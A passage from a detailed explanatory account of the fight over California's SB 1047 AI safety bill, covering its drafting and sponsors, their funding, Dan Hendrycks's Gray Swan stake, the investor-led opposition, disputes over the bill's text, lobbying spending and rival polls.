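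The order of events makes the Action Fund look more like a lobbying arm that a charity set up when legislators started to call than a front group that a lobby created before looking for a legislator. The fund also had work outside California, since it registered federal lobbyists in late 2023. Still, the centre's expansion into lobbying and Wiener's interest in AI clearly reinforced each other.

Economic Security California Action's contribution to SB 1047 was CalCompute, a public computing cluster on which academics and others without venture capital could train AI models. Some accounts use the name of the group's national organisation, Economic Security Project Action, and CalMatters' *Economic Security Project Action* treats the two as related. When the Senate passed the bill in May 2024, the group put the cluster directly under the headline of its statement (Economic Security California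 Action, 2024). Alexander joked that this sponsor "isn't part of our conspiracy" and supposed that someone, he did not know who, had made a deal to combine its wish list with the safety groups'. The group kept pursuing CalCompute after the veto, and it became law in 2025 as part of SB 53.

### The case that effective altruists wrote it

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, made the fullest argument that SB 1047 was an effective-altruist bill. He did not oppose all regulation. When he debated Calvin on the May podcast, he said that existing agencies should deal with AI in their own fields, and that a central regulator would end up holding the technology back. In an August 2024 essay for Pirate Wires, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball asked why an ambitious San Francisco politician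 would alienate the technology industry for a small group of advocates.

Ball's answer began with the months after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, when policymakers felt they had to do something about AI but did not know what. He wrote that almost all the groups then working on AI policy came largely out of effective altruism and were funded by it, and that legislators listened to them because nobody else had turned up. In Washington, others soon joined the debate. The Senate invited more than 150 people to a series of forums, and in May 2024 its working group largely advised against rushing into onerous rules. Sacramento held no similar forums. Wiener turned to Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety, which had by then received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and they "drafted the bill in all but name".

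Ball thought Wiener trusted the safety groups because he had worked with effective altruists for years. Since at least 2018, Wiener had championed the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which wants cities to allow more housing. Open Philanthropy was the movement's first institutional funder and had given it around $5 million by late 2023. The nonprofit California YIMBY had received $500,000 of this by the time it sponsored SB 10, a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021. Ball added that Wiener and his colleagues saw themselves as the country's technology regulators because Congress would not act, so the safety groups were telling him what he wanted to hear.

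The housing link is the weakest part of Ball's case. He showed that Wiener and Open Philanthropy agreed about housing and had allies in common, but the money went to an advocacy group, and he cited no conversation between the senator and the grant-maker about AI. The timing also counts against him. In October 2023, a month after Wiener published his bill of intent, Open Philanthropy made what it called an "exit grant" to the Center for AI Safety, an odd time to stop funding the group if it had been steering Wiener towards it. The salons and the girlfriend's briefing explain Wiener's interest more simply. They support a milder version of Ball's claim, which is that Wiener was persuaded by people worried about AI, many of whom lived in San Francisco, the city he represented.

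Ball was partly right that few others had taken part. Wiener told Semafor in February 2024 that he had discussed the bill with OpenAI before drafting began, so he had heard from at least one large company. But the sponsors filled in the details. Most of the industry took an interest only after a draft existed, so the sponsors' choices largely determined what it could object to.

As for "in all but name", California sponsors often help draft bills, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund openly called itself a sponsor. The centre seems to have written a large share of the bill. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported for Fortune that Hendrycks had played "a big role in drafting" it. Alexander wrote that much of the bill's detail came from its three sponsors, and Calvin said that they had put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's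 intentions. Pirate Wires pointed out that Hendrycks had posted a detailed defence of the provisions shortly after Wiener introduced them, though this shows only that he knew the text well.

Calvin insisted that Wiener and his legislative director made the final call on everything in the bill. He told 80,000 Hours that some legislators defer to staff and outside groups, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details". Calvin had a reason to say so, because a bill seen as a senator's own has a better chance than one seen as a lobby's. The bill's text offers some independent support for his account. According to Ball, the Center for AI Safety had proposed strict rules earlier in 2024 for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. SB 1047 started at 10^26, a thousand times higher, a figure taken from President Biden's executive order. It also left out licensing, strict liability (which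 would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful) and government testing, all of which Calvin said many people in AI safety wanted. These differences do not prove that Wiener overruled anyone, since lobbyists often ask only for what they think will pass, but they make it hard to read the bill as the centre's own programme.

### Changes to the text

The sponsors also had to share the text with people who disliked it. Between February and August 2024 Wiener accepted a long series of changes, among them these:

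| Change | Whose objection it answered |
|---|---|
| The bill covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train | Start-ups and people who feared it would protect large companies |
| A developer who spends at least $10 million modifying someone else's covered model takes on responsibility for the result | Open-source developers |
| The shutdown duty leaves out copies that the developer does not control | Open-source developers |
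| The state does not create a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic, and legislators worried about the budget |
| The attorney general can sue only once critical harm is imminent or has happened | Anthropic |
| Developers no longer make statements under penalty of perjury | Critics who warned that founders could go to prison |

Anthropic had been neutral and offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener made "a good fraction" of the changes the company wanted, some in a different form. Calvin thought Anthropic had a fair point about whether California, which had a record budget deficit, could fund a new regulator and find technical staff for it. Legislative staff also worked on the wording. In its spring analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee found a stray "in 2024" in the definition of a covered model, left over from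 earlier amendments, and Wiener agreed to remove it.

From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill, argued that Wiener had saved basic improvements to the bill for August, when they would do most to change the story in his favour, and that they "should have come in April". Wiener told Lawfare that he had shown "a real willingness" to make significant changes. He did make the largest package of amendments on 15 August, very late in the session, as a legislator concerned about the final vote probably would. But the committee's analysis shows that he was already amending the bill in the spring. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, called the August text less ambitious but probably better in its episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*.

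This evidence shows that Anthropic, which did not sponsor the bill, got a state agency removed from it, and that open-source developers won exceptions even though Ball believed effective altruists wanted to end open-source AI altogether. It does not show who wrote the original clauses. Many open-source developers still opposed the amended bill, objecting that a model's original developer could be responsible when someone else cheaply removed its safeguards. Calvin conceded that people could disagree about this in good faith.

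### Where the sponsors' money came from

Ball's figure of nearly $10 million was, if anything, too low. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists four grants totaling about $12.5 million. Ball may have counted only the two for general support, which total $9.2 million. But all four went to the research charity, and its lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047. The donor who can be traced to the lobbying arm is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and invested early in Anthropic. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes its grants.

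| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | $5,160,000 | November 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety, mainly for a philosophy fellowship | Open Philanthropy | $1,433,000 | February 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | $4,025,729 | April 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety, exit grant | Open Philanthropy | $1,866,559 | October 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | Tallinn | $893,000 | second half of 2023 |
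| Center for AI Safety | Tallinn | $1,300,000 | 2024 |
| Center for AI Safety | Tallinn | $1,146,000 | late 2024 |
| Action Fund | Tallinn | $600,000 | second half of 2023 |
| Action Fund | Tallinn | $1,000,000 | 2024 |
| Action Fund | Tallinn | $1,621,000 | late 2024 |

The centre depended heavily on Open Philanthropy in its early years. The November 2022 grant alone equalled more than three-quarters of the centre's income for that year, which Cause IQ puts at $6.66 million. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* counts $13 million in grants in tax filings for 2023 and 2024, of which $9.2 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, the exit grant was meant to cover about a year of operations. So Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding the centre before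 SB 1047 existed, but its last grant was probably still helping to fund the centre while the legislature debated the bill. The centre found other donors and took in $10.2 million in 2024. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* notes that no single funder gave half of that.

The Action Fund depended just as heavily on one donor. It raised $718,870 in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announcement lists a $600,000 grant to it from Tallinn. In 2024 it raised $3.53 million, according to its tax return on Siviq, a site that republishes such filings. The return omits the donors' names, but Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that Tallinn had already paid $1.12 million of his last grant in advance, on top of $1 million he gave separately that year. If all this money arrived in the years it was announced, he provided between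 64% and 76% of the Action Fund's donations in its first two years. Some of the last grant probably came too late to help SB 1047.

The critics mostly named the wrong donor, but the charge that effective altruist money funded the sponsor still stands. Tallinn has funded work on extinction risk for years, often through the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. The two groups also shared a president and a website. From the New World complained that people who believed in "human extinction" were paying the sponsor's salaries, which is a hostile but fair description.

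Tallinn also funded some of the people who explained or supported the bill. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 2024 gifts from Tallinn of $200,000 each to 80,000 Hours and to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose analysis Labenz recommended to listeners. It also lists $1.2 million for an AI safety project at HitRecord, the company of the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom Alexander described as a long-time effective altruist. Alexander was one of six people who advised Tallinn on the main part of the late 2024 round, which gave the Action Fund most of its $1.6 million. These people agreed with one another before the gifts were made, and the fund's list is public, but their financial ties are still a reason for care in counting them as independent voices for the bill.

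The Action Fund's spending does not look like that of a fake grassroots movement. In 2024 the fund had four employees, no members and a board of two. It reported $501,237 in lobbying fees, $476,914 in legal fees and $164 in advertising. It spent another $765,098 on services that the return does not describe, which could include public relations. The fund listed its sponsorship of SB 1047 on the return as one of the year's activities.

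Ball's essay mentions neither of the other sponsors, whose known donors were mostly different. Economic Security Project, the charity behind Economic Security California Action, began as a project of Chris Hughes and others, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks the funding of advocacy groups. Hughes co-founded Facebook, as Moskovitz did, but their giving has little in common. The charity's *Our Supporters* names the Ballmer Group, Hughes and his husband, Sean Eldridge, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation as the donors of $1 million or more in 2024. The Gates Foundation, the Families and Workers Fund and one anonymous donor gave at least $500,000 each. In November 2023 the Ford Foundation approved $1 million for the charity, partly to explore how public resources could shape markets, which is close to the idea behind CalCompute. Rockefeller Foundation's *Economic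 Security Project* lists a $100,000 grant from September 2024 for a meeting about publicly available AI resources. The lobbying arm's own donors are harder to trace, but the charity's are typical of a progressive organisation.

Encode Justice had little money from anyone. The funders that InfluenceWatch listed in spring 2024 were the Omidyar Network, America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individual donors. Susan Crown Exchange's *Tech and Society* also lists it among the youth groups that a technology fund supported. Money from donors focused on catastrophic risk came later. Tallinn's round in late 2024 gave it $50,000, including $10,000 it had already received as an advance. Four months after the veto, Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) announced a $250,000 grant from the institute, which campaigns against extreme risks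 from AI and other technologies. That grant came too late to have bought Encode's support for SB 1047, though it may have been a reward for it, and it gave critics a better argument when Encode sponsored SB 53.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Ball also argued that the people who write a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it. By the time he made this argument, amendments had weakened it by removing the Frontier Model Division and leaving only a small board in its place. A different accusation, about a company, did real damage.

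Hendrycks co-founded Gray Swan, which worked out of public view until July 2024. Its first products were Shade, which tests AI models for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a model built to resist misuse. Pirate Wires reported that week that the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's centre had helped to write a bill requiring outside audits of large AI models, and that Hendrycks part-owned what the site called an "AI safety compliance company". The site said he could profit from a market he had helped to create if the bill passed. It also suggested that Gray Swan might end up setting the standards everyone used to judge whether a model was safe.

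The site first reported that the Frontier Model Division would choose the auditors, which would have given a well-connected company an obvious way to get the work. It had to correct this because the bill let developers use third-party auditors.

Hendrycks replied that the bill called for the kind of audit an accounting firm such as PwC does, which would check whether a company had done what it said it would do, not whether its safety tests were good enough. He wrote that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer such audits and that he was not involved in any such effort. Pirate Wires called this "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". It argued that an accounting firm can only check records that exist, and that a developer would need a tool like Shade to produce them.

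That was a good point, because a company that sells tests and safeguards could sell them to developers whom the bill required to have both. But the market would have been small. When Calvin spoke to 80,000 Hours in August, no existing model was expensive enough to fall under the bill. He estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training. For a $100 million model, that is $1 million to $9 million, and much of it would have gone on the developer's own staff. The large companies also said they were already doing this kind of testing. Gray Swan had won a contract worth about £129,000 from the British government, so it had customers whether or not the bill passed.

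On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047, that it was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and that it would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. It also said that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance" of a financial conflict and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The denial covered audits, but Pirate Wires had already shifted its claim to testing. The divestment was the better answer because it removed his share of any profit from auditing or testing.

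Giving up his Gray Swan stake cost Hendrycks far less than the $20 million some of his admirers believed. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about that much in AI company equity after "trolls" tried to use it against him. After readers objected, Alexander added a footnote saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth nowhere near that amount. The $20 million was equity that Hendrycks says he turned down in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which he advised.

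The legislature passed SB 1047 a month after the divestment, and the bill's audit requirement would have begun more than a year later. Hendrycks would have made nothing from Gray Swan shares if Newsom had signed it. But he held the stake while his organisation was working on the bill, and he testified for it before a legislative committee on 2 July, before Gray Swan had announced itself to the public. Gray Swan's statement does not mention whether he had told Wiener or the committee about the company. The later sale does not show whether he had, and a legislator would reasonably have wanted to know about the stake, however small it was.

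The divestment also could not address motives other than money. Hendrycks still advised Gray Swan, his former partners still owned their shares, and a law based on his ideas would have made him more influential, as it would any expert who helps write a law, including those who work for industry. In Andreessen's terms, Hendrycks had looked like a bootlegger for a few weeks and went back to being a Baptist when he gave up the shares. In November 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models, again without equity. He told Fortune that the job paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI.

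## Summer 2024: The campaign against SB 1047 and the charge turned back

By the time Pirate Wires reported on Gray Swan in July 2024, investors were already running a public campaign against SB 1047. Large technology companies, trade associations, some well-known academics and a few small advocacy groups also wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. Its supporters answered the charge against them with a similar one, saying that rich investors had organised the opposition to protect their money and that some opponents had not disclosed what they stood to lose.

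### The investors' campaign

Andreessen Horowitz was the loudest opponent. The firm launched a website, stopsb1047.com, where it warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and offered Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In June the firm and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator published a letter of opposition signed by 140 AI start-up founders, according to Gorrell's *Gavin Newsom Vetos Effective Altruism's AI Bill in Win for Silicon Valley*. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* instead reports two letters, one from each firm, each signed by more than a hundred start-ups.

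The established companies were less conspicuous. Google's head of AI policy wrote to Assembly members and Newsom's administration in June, according to Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). An Assembly committee then listed Google as opposed unless Wiener amended the bill, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as opposed outright. The other leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, belonged to trade associations lobbying against the bill, though Transformer noted that members do not necessarily agree with everything their association does. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reported that opponents also hired prominent lobbying firms, some run by people with ties to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyist was one of Newsom's closest advisers, according to *Lies and deception* (2024), an attack on the firm's campaign that the journalist Garrison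 Lovely co-wrote.

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill. A Senate analysis listed over three opponents for every supporter, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus that investors had activated a network of AI companies and that polls showed much more public support than the tally suggested. A tally like this measures organisation more than opinion, because a venture firm with money in nearly 100 AI companies can collect signatures much faster than a nonprofit with four employees.

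Some of the harshest language came from the Alliance for the Future, a small Washington nonprofit directed by Brian Chau, who also wrote the newsletter From the New World. The alliance's *About Us* describes a coalition formed "to oppose the escalating panic around AI", and its board includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the effective accelerationism movement. The alliance's call to action warned of a state division with "police powers" that could jail developers "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Transformer quoted those lines in *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, a hostile profile that otherwise has little to do with the bill. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned under their own names, but the alliance's page lists its board and staff but no donors.

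### "Doomer billionaires"

Opponents made the charge about effective altruism mostly in social media posts and newsletters. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to the movement, some of them funded by Jaan Tallinn, with the comment "EA just doing EA things", as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. In August, *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in Chau's newsletter, accused "unscientific Doomer billionaires" of paying the salaries of a sponsor. A critic quoted in The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* wrote of "a handful of delusional think tanks". Ball more politely called the bill's supporters "a small part of the AI world".

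The word "cult" also came up, but the evidence for who used it is poor. *Yann LeCun Labels California SB1047 Author as "Doomsday Cult Master"* (2024) attributed the phrase in its title to LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. It also misidentified the bill's author as Nirit Weiss-Blatt, one of the safety movement's best-known critics, so it is not a reliable source for what LeCun wrote. Andreessen's phrase "doomer astroturf" appeared a year later in The Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025), a story about election money.

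Tan's list correctly showed that several supporters shared donors. Chau made a fuller case in Reason, where he named Sam Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Tallinn as the safety movement's funders. But Bankman-Fried's fortune had collapsed more than a year before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and Tallinn is the only one of the three known to have funded the sponsor's lobbying arm. To argue that the movement was a fringe, Chau listed eminent academics who opposed the bill, among them Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng. Their opposition shows that experts disagreed, but it does not make the bill's supporters a fringe, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, had endorsed it.

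Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, made a more personal accusation in a post on X on 26 May. He called Dan Hendrycks charming and "incredibly dangerous", and accused him of hiding the bill's real aims, which Jeffries said included destroying open-source AI. As evidence, Jeffries cited the bill's wording and Hendrycks's belief that there was an 80% chance of AI killing everyone. But that belief was no secret, and Hendrycks's centre was famous for a public statement about extinction. Jeffries had a better argument about the bill's wording, which Wiener had to change twice.

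### The firms and the senator exchange letters

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) replied to the campaign in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that Y Combinator had been among the first organisations he approached in 2023 and that neither it nor a16z had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. But Chris Lengerich of Context Fund, an open-source group, told Pirate Wires that his group had spent about a month asking Wiener's office for amendments without getting any. Ng told Fortune that changes to the bill since his call with Wiener had not met the technology world's concerns.

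Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, answered on 2 August with a 14-page letter, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He called Wiener's aim of protecting Californians "laudable" and argued about the bill's text. He never mentioned effective altruists, their donors or doomers, although the firm's co-founder had called the worry about AI risk a cult.

In late September, Brookings compared four of the opponents' main claims about SB 1047 with the bill's text. It judged that opponents had misrepresented the bill on three and was less sure about the fourth, which concerned the shutdown rule.

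Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not count. Brookings agreed, and added that perjury charges are rare and convictions even rarer.

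Ramaswamy made the complaint more carefully. He conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about intent, but objected that company officers would have to swear to estimates of very uncertain risks. He argued that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could imagine, which would make the certificates less informative. Brookings accepted that the right penalty was a separate question and mentioned a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the rule. When Wiener replaced perjury with civil liability in August, Chau treated the concession as proof that the original claim had been right, writing that the bill would now fine researchers "instead of arresting" them for publishing open-source models.

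The second dispute was over how safe a developer had to show its model to be. According to *Lies and deception*, Andreessen Horowitz had said that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". By August the firm had switched to a fairer objection, that the bill explained only what reasonable assurance was not. Brookings thought the misrepresentation had probably helped get the standard removed. The replacement, "reasonable care", was probably less demanding, but courts had centuries of practice applying it.

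The opponents' strongest objection was to the shutdown rule. A developer cannot switch off copies of an open model that other people have downloaded, so requiring this would in effect ban releasing one. Li wrote in Fortune that this "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community". Wiener had already responded to a similar claim from Y Combinator. His July letter said a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession.

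Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the amended text limited the duty to derivatives the developer controlled, but put no such limit on the covered model itself. Brookings found the same tension and would not simply call Li's claim a misrepresentation. The final amendments added the limit. Brookings maintained that versions before June had been unambiguous, but the passage Jeffries quoted in May referred to computers in the possession of "a person", which need not mean the developer. *Lies and deception* cited Wiener's assurance to show that the open-source claim was one of the firm's two main falsehoods, but on this point the firm's reading of the bill was more accurate than Wiener's description.

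The bill might have discouraged open models however well it was worded. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the best open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that a company had failed to take reasonable care by releasing a dangerous model without restrictions, though Brookings added that existing law might already lead to the same result.

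According to Brookings, the most widespread misrepresentation was that the bill applied directly to start-ups, small businesses and academics. Li had written that it would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs". Ramaswamy argued that the $100 million threshold meant little because many AI start-ups had raised more than that, but a start-up does not necessarily spend all the money it raises on training one model. He also claimed that at least three existing models, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4, already exceeded the bill's limit of 3×10^25 operations. That limit applied only to models made by fine-tuning, or further training, a model the bill already covered. Well-funded companies had trained all three of his examples from scratch, for which the limit was 10^26.

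The firm did find a gap in the rules on fine-tuning, which then set a threshold in computing operations but not in dollars. Wiener added the $10 million minimum two weeks later. Brookings also granted that the May draft was flawed, because one company could alter another's model indefinitely and leave the original developer liable. Start-ups also had an indirect worry. Many build on large models made by others, and Ramaswamy warned that they could suddenly lose access if the attorney general had a model shut down. Saying that the bill does not regulate start-ups does not address this worry.

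Brookings examined only opponents' statements, but Wiener's July letter also contained an error. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to Brookings' account of the amendments, the bill then allowed the state to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had happened. Anthropic was asking him to change this provision, and he did in August.

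Other parts of the 14 pages raised questions that only a court could have settled. Ramaswamy argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate trade and did not require developers to have any link to California. Wiener had assured the firms that it covered only developers who did business there. The firm also argued that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not model development, and Brookings regarded this argument as part of a genuine disagreement about policy.

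### Lofgren's objections

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, according to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce letter. She thought the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had made a similar complaint about Congress in 2023.

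Wiener answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), objecting that opponents "regularly dismiss bill supporters as 'doomers'". He wrote that existential risks were "not the focus of this legislation", which dealt with dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on the power grid. He listed nine other California bills on deepfakes, discrimination and similar problems, and noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some of those bills. His description fits the bill's definition of critical harm, but it does less to explain why the Center for AI Safety, whose best-known statement was about extinction, wanted the bill.

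The two also disagreed about whether the safety standards the bill referred to existed yet. Wiener cited a detailed draft from NIST, the federal standards agency, but admitted that the final guidance was not out yet. In a later letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats argued that restricting open models in California would achieve little, since Californians could download models released in another state. Wiener's rule about doing business in California would have covered a company like Meta, but not a foreign developer with no business in the state.

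Lofgren's critics looked for a motive. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reported that she had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology companies and venture capitalists and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. These ties are fair to disclose, but Lofgren had already signed the Science Committee's letter criticising AI safety research in December 2023, before SB 1047 existed. The donations don't prove that she was acting for Google, just as Open Philanthropy's grants don't prove that its recipients were insincere.

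### Lobbying money

Companies, unions and other groups spent nearly $168 million lobbying in California between July and September 2024, a record for one quarter, as CalMatters (2024) calculated from state data. Google spent the most, $10.7 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reported $501,237 in lobbying fees for all of 2024, in Washington and Sacramento combined.

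Google was also fighting a bill that would have made it pay news outlets, which probably explains most of the increase in its spending. LAist reported that Google's filing covered more than 30 bills and did not divide the money among them, so the 20-to-1 ratio does not measure what each side spent on SB 1047, and California's records cannot supply those figures. In the first half of the year, Google had averaged about $261,000 a quarter, which means six months of its ordinary lobbying in California cost about as much as the Action Fund's lobbying for the year. Still, an opponent could spend far more when a bill mattered to it. Google's total for that one quarter was about three times what the Action Fund raised in all of 2024.

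### Li's company and the investors' interests

Li was the best example of an opponent with an undisclosed interest. Known as the "godmother of AI", she was cited by politicians as an academic authority, but she had also founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Lovely reported in August that Fortune had published Li's article against the bill without mentioning the investment. When Fortune (2024) covered the veto, it noted that World Labs had raised $230 million and mentioned her article in the next sentence.

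The investment does not show that the firm told Li what to write. Much of her case concerned university researchers, who depend on open models, and academics with no known stake in World Labs agreed with her. But World Labs had enough money that it might one day have trained a model the bill covered, and readers should have known that the bill's loudest opponent had invested in the company. Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan had raised the same problem.

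*Lies and deception* reports that Nancy Pelosi cited both Li's article and a letter from several members of Congress when she came out against the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members of Congress in its letter of opposition. Opponents of SB 1047 were now citing one another, a practice similar to the one the Science Committee had complained about in 2023, when it called AI safety research "often self-referential".

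Andreessen Horowitz presented itself as a defender of "little tech". Lovely pointed out that it had also invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and that Andreessen sat on the board of Facebook's parent company. Y Combinator owned a stake in OpenAI too. The firms had warned that the bill would protect the largest AI companies from competition, but those companies mostly opposed it. That makes it hard to see SB 1047 as the kind of regulatory capture Andreessen had described in 2023, and it means that the firms' interests in both large and small companies favored opposing the bill. Ramaswamy's letter opened with the firm's AI investments, so its general interest was never hidden. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm and one of the bill's most forceful critics, acknowledged after the veto that "clearly I've got a bias", as Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive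 the AI regulation conversation anymore*.

### Was either campaign astroturf?

California bars lobbyists from astroturfing, or trying to create a "fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" towards a bill, according to the FPPC, the state's political ethics agency. AB 1736, introduced by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, would extend the ban to organisations that employ lobbyists. It would also bar those organisations from writing to officials in the name of invented people, or of real people without their consent.

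The investors' campaign does not seem to fit that description. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website and wrote a letter for other people to send, but those who sent it chose to do so, and the founders who signed the June letter were real. Some of those founders presumably relied on the two firms for money, as the Action Fund relied on Tallinn. Wiener and Lovely both accused the firms of misleading real supporters, not of inventing them. Misleading supporters may be worse for public debate, but it is a different offence. A founder who signed because he wrongly thought he might go to prison did still oppose the bill.

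Roughly the same is true of the sponsors. They had put their names on the bill, their main donors published their grants, and Chau's examples of their "dirty tricks" were about presentation. He complained, for instance, that the Center for AI Safety had advertised the "elimination" of the Frontier Model Division even though a Board of Frontier Models remained. The board did remain, but with a narrower job.

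The independence of a few smaller groups that opposed the bill is harder to judge. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the nonprofit Digital First Project among the signatories of a coalition letter against the bill. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it* later questioned that group's independence from Targeted Victory, a consultancy that Meta had hired in 2022 to turn the public against TikTok. Digital First Project ran advertisements against TikTok in early 2023. That is a good reason to ask who was behind its other campaigns, but it is not evidence that anyone paid for its signature on the SB 1047 letter. Chau, of the Alliance for the Future, objected to billionaires paying the salaries at the Center for AI Safety, but his own organisation's website does not say who paid his salary.

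## Polls, endorsements and the veto of SB 1047

Neither side in the fight over SB 1047 seems to have invented its supporters. The charge that the bill would have had little support without the donors is harder to settle. The sponsors replied that most Californians wanted the bill, and opponents produced a poll that found the opposite.

### The rival polls

Between May and September 2024, groups that had taken a side commissioned or ran at least eight polls on the bill. The busiest was the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to press for action against catastrophic risks from AI. Six of the polls show the range of results:

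| Who commissioned or ran it | Dates (2024) | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | 77% for |
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% for, 20% against |
| AI Policy Institute | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | 65% for, 25% against |
| California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% for, 46% against |
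| Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor's national organisation | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% for, 12% against |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% for, 25% against |

Question wording, not a loss of support, explains why polls a week apart put support for SB 1047 at 65% and 28%. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, lists the questions his firm asked for the Chamber. Interviewees first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would make "small startup companies" risk "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies to leave. The question gave no argument for the bill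 and did not say what the bill was supposed to prevent.

The Chamber gave its result to a Politico newsletter before it released the questions. Garrison Lovely, who sympathised with the bill, obtained the wording and published it in The American Prospect. A Chamber spokesperson told him that the wording came directly from the bill's language on penalties. That is about half right. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), fines could reach 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations. The developer of a $100 million model could therefore owe $10 million to $30 million, but few small start-ups train such models. Wiener said that the Chamber had described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

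The sponsors' own polls, by contrast, were worded in the bill's favor. For David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), interviewers described a law under which companies would test for dangers such as "shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons" and add "reasonable safeguards", but mentioned no costs or objections. YouGov used nearly the same description in September and got nearly the same result. It then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows no "not sure" option for that question, although 10% had been unsure on the previous one. The result was 80% for signing and 20% for rejecting, and Economic Security Project Action headlined its press release *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

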